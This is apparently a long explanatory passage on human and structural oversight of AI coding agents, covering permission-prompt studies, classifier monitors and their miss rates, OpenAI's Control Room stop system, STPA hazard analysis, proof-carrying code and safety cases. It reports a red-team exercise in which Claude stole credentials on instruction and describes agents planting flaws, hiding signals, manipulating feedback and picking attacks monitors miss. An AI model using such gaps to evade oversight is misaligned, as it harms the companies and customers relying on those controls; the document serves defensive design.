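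A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 99% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests. To find out what users would do with a harmful request, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

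Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks each action in place of the user, which blocked 89% of them. The published totals are enough to calculate how much the testers' refusals and auto mode's blocks overlapped.

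| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, which is the problem with adding a second monitor that resembles the first.

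Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers were also working on code that was not their own, and people may take more care with their own files. Figures from real use also favor auto mode but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the sessions.

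Auto mode is itself a monitor and can also miss misbehavior. When Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples of misbehavior, it missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible if users review a few such changes carefully, but the study gives little reason to expect much from their review after dozens of prompts in one afternoon.

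### Users who stop reviewing

Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. Many of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, which is easy to do.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

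These users have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be a better use of their attention, but Anthropic points out that it works only if they are skilled and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course. Watching is harder when several agents run at once, and noticing an irreversible action after it happens is too late.

Anthropic's other response, introduced in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), was a sandbox that lets the agent change files only in its working folder and contact only approved servers. The agent rarely needs to ask permission within those limits, so the number of prompts fell by 84%.

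Fewer prompts may help people concentrate, but even the fresh testers refused only about one dangerous command in six. The sandbox helps more by limiting the damage a careless approval can do inside it. But users can still grant exceptions, and a tired user may let a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic did not expect typical users of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, to judge technical commands. The original design put the whole agent in a virtual machine, and no component had the authority to let it out.

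A harmful request can also come from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that included stealing credentials. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. Asking the employee for approval would have added little protection, since the employee had supplied the instructions and thought they were harmless. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking its access to the credentials, would have prevented the theft.

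### Control Room

When a reviewer does notice a problem, the harm continues until somebody stops the agent. The total exposure is

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop.

In September's breach at OpenAI, the last of these took far longer than the first because the automatic shutdown failed. The company has since introduced a 35-second halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind it, which covers every research job that uses a model.

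*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how the system works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or pauses the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not.

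The 35-second delay comes from a cache of recent permission checks, the kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate. During that time, an agent that copies 1,000 customer records a second could take 35,000, but it could take no more than fifty if its credential allowed only fifty an hour. Refusing further output might not end a program that the agent had already started on another machine, so the company needs a separate way to stop such programs.

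Control Room shortens only the last of the three times, and detection may never happen. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. A faster switch would make no difference against an agent that chose one of the 20 undetected attacks.

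The fail-closed part of the design doesn't depend on detecting misbehavior. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns, so an agent cannot keep itself running by disabling the switch. According to 凤凰网, this covers all of OpenAI's research on its leading models, and the company is extending it to other research.

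A company could apply the same principle to time by having each job's permission expire after, say, eight hours unless a person renews it. As with the quotas described earlier, a misbehaving agent would then stop when its permission expired, even if nobody had noticed the misbehavior. But a person who renews forty permissions every morning will soon renew them without looking.

### Making review less dependent on vigilance

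Anthropic's data give some reason to ask people fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Many of those rejections were probably about taste or approach rather than safety, but they still show that people read the plans and formed opinions of them. A plan protects the company only if the agent has to follow it, so software should block actions that the approved plan doesn't include.

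For the most dangerous actions, software can refuse to proceed until two people have approved. This rule is less useful for catching errors than for protecting against a single person who has been tricked, bribed or rushed. If each reviewer misses 86% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, two would together miss about 75% even if their errors were independent. In practice, each may assume that the other has looked carefully, and having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments. The rule works best when the second person has a different job and reviews the request separately, without seeing the first person's verdict.

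Delays help with irreversible actions. If an agent asks to delete customer records, the system can hide them at once but wait a week before erasing them. During that week, a customer or a colleague may notice that something is missing, and staff can restore it. This can work even if the original reviewer wasn't alert, as long as somebody notices in time. If the agent asks to send data outside the company, the wait has to come before the transfer.

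The company can also reduce expected losses by limiting what each approval grants, even if reviewers are no more attentive. Suppose a reviewer misses 86.4% of dangerous requests. If one approval gives access to the live servers, where the worst action costs $10 million, the expected loss from a dangerous request is $8.64 million. If the approval covers only a test environment that costs $20,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is $17,280.

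Splitting tasks this way conflicts with the advice to ask fewer questions. A sandbox reduces this conflict by allowing harmless steps automatically, so people decide only about steps that affect anything outside it.

### The case for human review

Some of the actions that structural limits permit will be wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. For example, an agent asked to speed up a website might propose removing a page that a few customers depend on. The agent's permissions allow this, and a monitor looking for sabotage is unlikely to flag it, but someone who knows those customers would object. Doctors use the same kind of knowledge when they override a useless drug alert. People did poorly with permission prompts because they had to spot a rare danger in a stream of technical commands, which is a bad test of what human reviewers can contribute.

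Review also settles who is accountable. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can reasonably ask who allowed it, and the company needs a person with the authority to answer and to change the arrangement. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that a person with little real control over an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An engineer who must approve 300 commands a day is in roughly that position. It is fairer to also hold accountable the manager who set that workload.

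Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who can get credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone has not reliably prevented it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

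The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. It suggested final deadlines of December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list, so the company that runs one mostly has to decide for itself which actions a person should approve.

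## Hazard analysis of an AI coding agent

Before a company can decide which of an agent's actions should require a person's approval and which the agent should be unable to take, it needs a list of what could go wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, starts from the harm and works back to the people and programs that should have prevented it. Examining only how each component might fail would miss accidents in which every component works as designed, like the one in which engineers themselves copied the agent's scripts to the live servers.

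### The four steps of STPA

Consider an agent that updates software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other people write and maintain. Most companies' software relies on many of them. When a new version of a library comes out, the agent changes the version number in the company's code, rewrites any lines that the new version breaks, runs the tests and submits the result.

The analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible consider unacceptable. For this agent they might be deleted data, leaked secrets and a flaw planted in the delivered code. They also list hazards in Leveson's sense, which are dangerous states of the whole system, such as "the agent has permissions that its task does not need". Calling these "hazardous states" avoids confusion with things that are also called hazards, such as solvents and credentials.

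Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what. Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that a controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Here the security team sets the agent's permissions, an engineer assigns jobs and approves changes, the agent edits the code, and release software copies the code to the live servers. Each controller sends commands to whatever it controls, gets feedback from it, and has a picture of that thing's current state, which may be wrong.

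The analysts then take each command and work out how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which the security team's power to grant access illustrates:

- The team doesn't grant access, so the agent can't fetch a fix for a known flaw.
- The team grants access that the job doesn't need.
- The team grants access at the wrong time, for example before anyone has checked the sandbox.
- The team leaves the access in place after the job has ended.

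In the last step, the analysts work out why each of these could happen. The team might have good information and still decide badly, or its information might be late or false. A correct command might also never arrive, or arrive and have no effect. The analysts use the answers to write constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn from rewards, counts this as a separate fifth step. It also describes STPA as a worst-case method. The analysis doesn't require probabilities, so a company can use it without knowing its monitor's miss rate.

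### Three methods applied to one laboratory

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent working inside an AI laboratory. They reconstructed a generic laboratory from public documents and assumed that it already had access controls, monitoring, human review and some sandboxing. They chose not to estimate probabilities, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has occurred to provide data.

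The researchers used STPA to identify six losses and eight hazardous states. In one state, the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and respond. In another, the laboratory depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown. The researchers give the example of a safety team that stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen without any component breaking, either because the team recognized the problem but had to wait for approval or because the warning was stuck in a queue.

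For each of eight hazardous states, Carlucci and colleagues wrote three constraints: one to prevent the state, one to get out of it, and one to repair the damage. The constraints for getting out of a state all begin by requiring the laboratory to detect it, but most of these states are easier to detect than sabotage. A program can find excess permissions by comparing what the agent has with what its task requires, without judging the agent's behavior. If the agent is outpacing its overseers, the laboratory can slow it down or hold its output until they catch up.

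Their second method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, is a way to find gaps in a written description of how an organization is supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues compiled such a description from the companies' published safety policies and current law, and found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents contain a lot about sandboxes, access controls and monitoring, but little about who writes the rules these mechanisms enforce. They name an official who can let staff use a model before its audit is complete, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict its use. The researchers acknowledge that a company may well have such a person without saying so publicly.

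The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. It produced four patterns:

- **Drift.** Several controls weaken together because they respond to the same pressures. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows.
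- **A new model.** An upgrade changes the agent's abilities overnight, but the monitors are still tuned to its predecessor.
- **Saturation.** The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge its later work.
- **Anchoring.** Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to confirm the explanation instead of forming their own view.

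Drift is a particular problem for controls against rare sabotage. A rule that has caught nothing in two years may be useless, or the one event it was written for may not have happened yet. Structural limits drift too, since every exception to a permission limit gives the agent access to more.

These findings are more useful as a checklist than as evidence of what happens in real laboratories. The third method is meant for observing people at work, which Carlucci and colleagues couldn't do. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately undermining the controls. A language model generated the first list of explanations for unsafe commands, and the researchers say other analysts could reasonably reach different results. They decline to rank the dangers without operational data.

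A company can collect that kind of data about itself. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to permissions, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity. They would have the company publish only summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

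### Why people don't use the controls they have

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of loss of control by whether they arise in the controller, in the thing it controls, or in the channels that carry commands and feedback. STAMP, the theory behind STPA, treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts. Analysts can use the paper's table of causes as prompts for the last step of STPA.

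Some of the prompts cover an AI system that resists control. It might manipulate the feedback its controllers receive, or obey commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. The controllers may also underestimate the system and rely on safeguards designed for a weaker one.

Other prompts concern people who have a working control and don't use it. Managers may know that they should take a system offline but refuse because the business depends on it. After a period without accidents, they may conclude that a safety rule was unnecessary and relax it. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find controls that have weakened, and checks whenever the system changes.

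The staff could easily come to depend on the library agent. If none of them has updated a library by hand for two years, stopping the agent means leaving known flaws unfixed, and managers will hesitate to do it. Keeping an ordinary update program in working order would make the agent easier to stop.

Barrett and colleagues studied one simple control structure, in which people control a system that includes an AI, and tried their table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. They say no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee finding every danger. Fillingham worked on both this study and the one on coding agents, so the similarities between them are not independent confirmation.

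### Turning constraints into software

A constraint written in English still has to be turned into something software can enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In the example, a user books a medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, revealing the appointment. Nobody attacks the agent, and each tool it uses works correctly.

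The researchers use a version of STPA to list everyone the agent affects, what each person values, and how the agent could damage it. For example, the user values privacy, so the agent must not disclose personal reasons for moving a meeting. A program can't check that requirement as worded, so the researchers restate it as a rule about data: event details are private to the people attending the event, and no email may contain data its recipient isn't allowed to see.

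Software outside the agent would then sort its actions into four groups: those it always blocks, those it allows without asking, those it asks the user about, and those the agent must take, such as notifying every attendee after moving a meeting. Most permission systems only forbid actions, but omissions can also cause harm. The library agent, for example, might be required to run all the tests after every version change.

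Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified description of a system for ways to break a rule. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The search was exhaustive only up to a limited number of steps, and it covered a model of the system because the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules. The result also depends on correct privacy labels.

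### The library agent, level by level

The table applies the hierarchy of controls to the library agent. It assumes that the agent may be working against the company and that no monitor will notice.

| Loss | Level | Measure | What it assumes | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Elimination | The agent has no credential for live data or backups | No other service will delete data for it | Its code may delete data later |
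| Deleted data | Substitution | Tests use made-up records | The records resemble real ones | Faults that only real data reveal |
| Deleted data | Engineering control | The agent works in a disposable sandbox | The sandbox holds | An unknown flaw in the sandbox |
| Deleted data | Administrative control | An engineer approves code that deletes records | The engineer understands it | Approval out of habit |
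| Deleted data | Protective equipment | The company keeps backups that live software can't alter | Staff have practiced restoring them | Data added since the last backup |
| Leaked secrets | Elimination | Staff remove keys and customer data from everything the agent can read | They find them all | The source code, which the agent has to read |
| Leaked secrets | Substitution | A one-hour credential for one project replaces an engineer's key | The agent can't obtain a broader one | Misuse of that project for an hour |
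| Leaked secrets | Engineering control | The sandbox connects only to a stored collection of libraries | That service can't pass messages on | Hidden signals, and secrets inside the delivered code |
| Leaked secrets | Administrative control | Engineers may not paste keys into requests | They follow the rule | One hurried engineer |
| Leaked secrets | Protective equipment | Software replaces every key each week | Old keys stop working | Use of a stolen key before then |
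| Planted flaw | Elimination | Staff delete libraries that the product doesn't need | Nothing depends on them | Every library that remains |
| Planted flaw | Substitution | An ordinary program makes simple version changes | Most updates need nothing more | Code that the agent still writes |
| Planted flaw | Engineering control | Software rejects changes outside certain files | Those files can't do much harm | A flaw in a permitted file |
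| Planted flaw | Administrative control | An engineer reviews each change | The engineer would recognize the flaw | A flaw that looks like an honest mistake |
| Planted flaw | Protective equipment | The company releases updates in stages and can withdraw them | Harm appears early | A flaw that stays inactive until later |

Suppose, using invented figures, that deleting the live data would cost $3 million and leaking the customer records would cost $7 million. An agent with an engineer's credentials could do both, causing a $10 million loss. With the measures against deletion and leaks in place, the most the agent could delete directly is its own sandbox, which would cost $2,000 to rebuild. The most it could leak directly is the source code, which would cost perhaps $200,000. If the assumptions in the table are true, these reductions hold even when nobody notices misbehavior.

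### Harm through the authorized channel

The risk from a planted flaw hardly shrinks. The agent has to deliver code, and once the release software copies that code to the live servers, the code runs with the live software's permissions. A flaw could then delete the database or let an outsider copy the customer records. The agent doesn't need access to the live servers, because the company itself moves the flawed code past every barrier. Under the earlier bound, the worst harm the agent could cause is still $10 million.

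The limits still help, because serious harm now has to come through the delivered code, which the company can inspect before running it. Carlucci and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They dropped a pattern in which data leaked through side effects, because their assumed safeguards made it unrealistic, but kept the patterns that weaken code review. They also note that the companies' monitors usually examine a session after it has finished, so a warning may arrive after the code is in use.

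The company can also restrict what the delivered code can do when it runs. A library that formats dates doesn't need to read customer records. If it runs in a separate process without access to them, a flaw in it can't expose them, even if every reviewer missed it. This applies least privilege to the code the agent writes as well as to the agent. But libraries usually run inside the program that uses them and share all its permissions, so separating them takes considerable engineering. And some code, such as the part that handles logins, needs dangerous permissions to do its job.

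### Code that comes with a proof

For some kinds of flaw, the company could refuse any code that doesn't come with a mathematical proof that the flaw is absent. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, and it works as follows:

1. The company writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do or must never do.
2. The agent writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input.
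3. A small program, the proof checker, verifies each step of the proof.
4. The release software accepts the code only if the whole proof is valid.

A program can check a proof mechanically, even though finding the proof can be very hard. Checking requires no trust in the agent or knowledge of its intentions, so a deceptive agent gains nothing from a persuasive explanation. The core of the checker can also be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

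The proof checker applies default deny to code. It rejects any code that lacks a valid proof, including code with a flaw nobody has seen before, whereas a monitor searches for bad code. It also rejects harmless code when the agent can't find a proof, so the company loses useful work.

However, the protection covers only what the specification states. Suppose the agent must write a function that sorts customers' names, and the specification says that the output must be in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and so does one that returns the same name a hundred times. The company can add that the output must contain exactly the same names as the input. Even then, the function could send the list to an outside server while sorting it, unless the specification also forbids network connections.

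If the checker works correctly, it catches all the flaws that the specification forbids, and only those. An agent working against the company would therefore look for harmful behavior that the specification permits. The company shouldn't let the agent write the specification, or at least shouldn't accept one that no person has read. The proof also has to describe the program that will run. If another tool translates the code before release, a fault in that tool can introduce behavior that the proof doesn't cover.

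This method suits library updates better than most other programming tasks. When the agent rewrites a few lines only because a library has renamed a function, the specification can require the new code to give the same output as the old code for every input. Staff could use one such specification for hundreds of updates, so they would have time to read it carefully. But this requirement would preserve any flaw in the old code, and it can't apply when an update is meant to change the program's behavior, as most security fixes are. For those updates, someone has to state exactly what should change.

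Proving that an entire product is correct would require a specification of everything it does, which could be as long and as hard to check as the code. Companies can start by proving narrow properties, such as "this function never writes outside its own memory" or "this module never opens a network connection". The second property may not need a proof, because a sandbox around the running module can enforce it.

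### Narrower deliveries

The company can also limit what the agent can put into its deliveries. Many updates require only a new version number. For these, the agent could fill in a form with two fields, the library and the version, and ordinary software could make the change. This resembles Lampson's fixed form for a bill, which leaves little room for a hidden message. If the form offers eight versions of a library, the agent's choice of version conveys only three bits (2³ = 8), whereas it could otherwise write thousands of lines.

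A bad choice can still do harm. An agent might pick an old version with a known flaw, so the software should offer only versions with no known flaws. An agent that has discovered a flaw nobody else knows about could still choose the version that contains it, and its reason wouldn't appear in the two-field form.

Narrow deliveries also give reviewers less to read. Suppose the company makes 1,000 updates a year and has 100 hours to review them, and 850 of the updates need only a new version number. Reviewers would have six minutes per update if they read them all, but 40 minutes if they read only the 150 that contain new code. They may still miss a well-hidden flaw, but they have time to work out what the code does before they read the agent's explanation.

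The company can use the same approach to decide which jobs to give the agent. Doshi and colleagues favor single-task agents over general-purpose ones because people can state precisely what a single-task agent must never do. An agent that only updates libraries has no reason to change the login system, so the release software can reject any such change without examining it. If an update requires changes to the login system, the company can give the job to an engineer.

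### Staged release and reversal

In a staged release, an update first goes to a small share of the live servers and reaches the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If a flaw would cost $10 million across all the servers, and the damage is proportional to the number of servers affected, releasing it to 1% of them limits the loss to $100,000. The company only has to notice the damage, not understand the flaw or know whether the agent planted it.

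Staged rollout works well for honest mistakes, which usually show up soon after release. A planted flaw can stay inactive until the update is everywhere, and an agent that knows the release schedule can plan around it. A backdoor causes no visible damage until somebody uses it. Updating only a few servers at first doesn't necessarily keep a leak small either, since one server with access to the whole customer database can leak all of it. Staging limits leaks only if each group of servers can reach only its own customers' data.

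Code changes are quick to reverse because the company keeps the old version and can reinstall it. The effects of code take longer to reverse. If an update deletes a column from the database, reinstalling the old program won't bring the column back. Engineers can avoid this by releasing an update that stops using the column, then deleting the column weeks later in a separate step. Carlucci and colleagues include a similar constraint, that the system must never depend on the agent in a way that prevents a return to an earlier state.

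Good records make a late discovery of misbehavior more useful. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' work, so that it can remove the effects. Similarly, if the company using the library agent marks every line the agent writes and later catches it planting a flaw in one product, the company can withdraw or recheck the agent's work in all the others. Even a single lucky detection can then lead the company to flaws that reviewers had missed for months.

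### Safety cases

The measures in the table depend on assumptions, so somebody has to collect evidence for those assumptions and keep it current. Other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes safety cases as documents that people maintain throughout a system's life. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adapts them to advanced AI models. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards would prevent the model from using one.

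OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines give a good idea of the evidence that a structural limit needs. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* divides the technical argument into how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. For containment, OpenAI wants several layers of protection around the sandbox and the systems that run it, continuous attempts to break them, and tamper-proof records of agents' activity.

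The company with the library agent could apply the same standard to the claim "The agent cannot delete live data". This claim depends on three narrower ones: the agent has no credential for the live database, no service it can reach will delete data for it, and its code can't run on the live servers before release. A list of active credentials supports the first. The second requires a map of every service the agent can reach, and attack tests in which people or models try to misuse those services. For the third, staff can try to release an unapproved change and confirm that the software blocks it.

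A single working route to the database disproves the claim that a structural limit leaves none, whereas a monitor can miss some attempts and still have its claimed detection rate. A year without incidents is weak evidence that no route exists, because perhaps nobody looked for one. Evidence also applies only to the setting it came from, so a test of one sandbox is weak evidence about another with different connections. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, for example, that the company's research environments differ from those in which customers use its released models.

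As 卜 reports, OpenAI also wants a member of another team to write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. This is a better task for people than approving commands, because the dissenter has explicit instructions to disagree. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Their veto partly fills the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in the published policies, which named nobody with the authority to restrict a model's use. These leaders may also want the run to succeed, though OpenAI tries to offset this by holding those responsible for a run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews.

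Some of the guidelines apply after approval. Under one, the affected training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. That protects against an alert that nobody reads, but not against a wrong decision to continue, like the one in June. The guidelines also describe a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw. For the library agent, the equivalent would be a list of events that suspend its work until staff have checked the argument again, including a new model, a new connection to the sandbox or a new exception to its permissions. Auditors should have enough access to verify that the company does this.

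An argument about planted flaws has to be weaker. The company can show that the agent delivers only version numbers for most updates, that separate processes restrict the running code, and that proofs rule out certain flaws. For the rest, it has to rely on reviewers, and nobody knows how often they miss hidden sabotage. Someone with the authority to refuse should decide whether to accept the remaining risk for each part of the product. That person may decide that engineers should keep updating the libraries themselves for the code that handles payments and logins.
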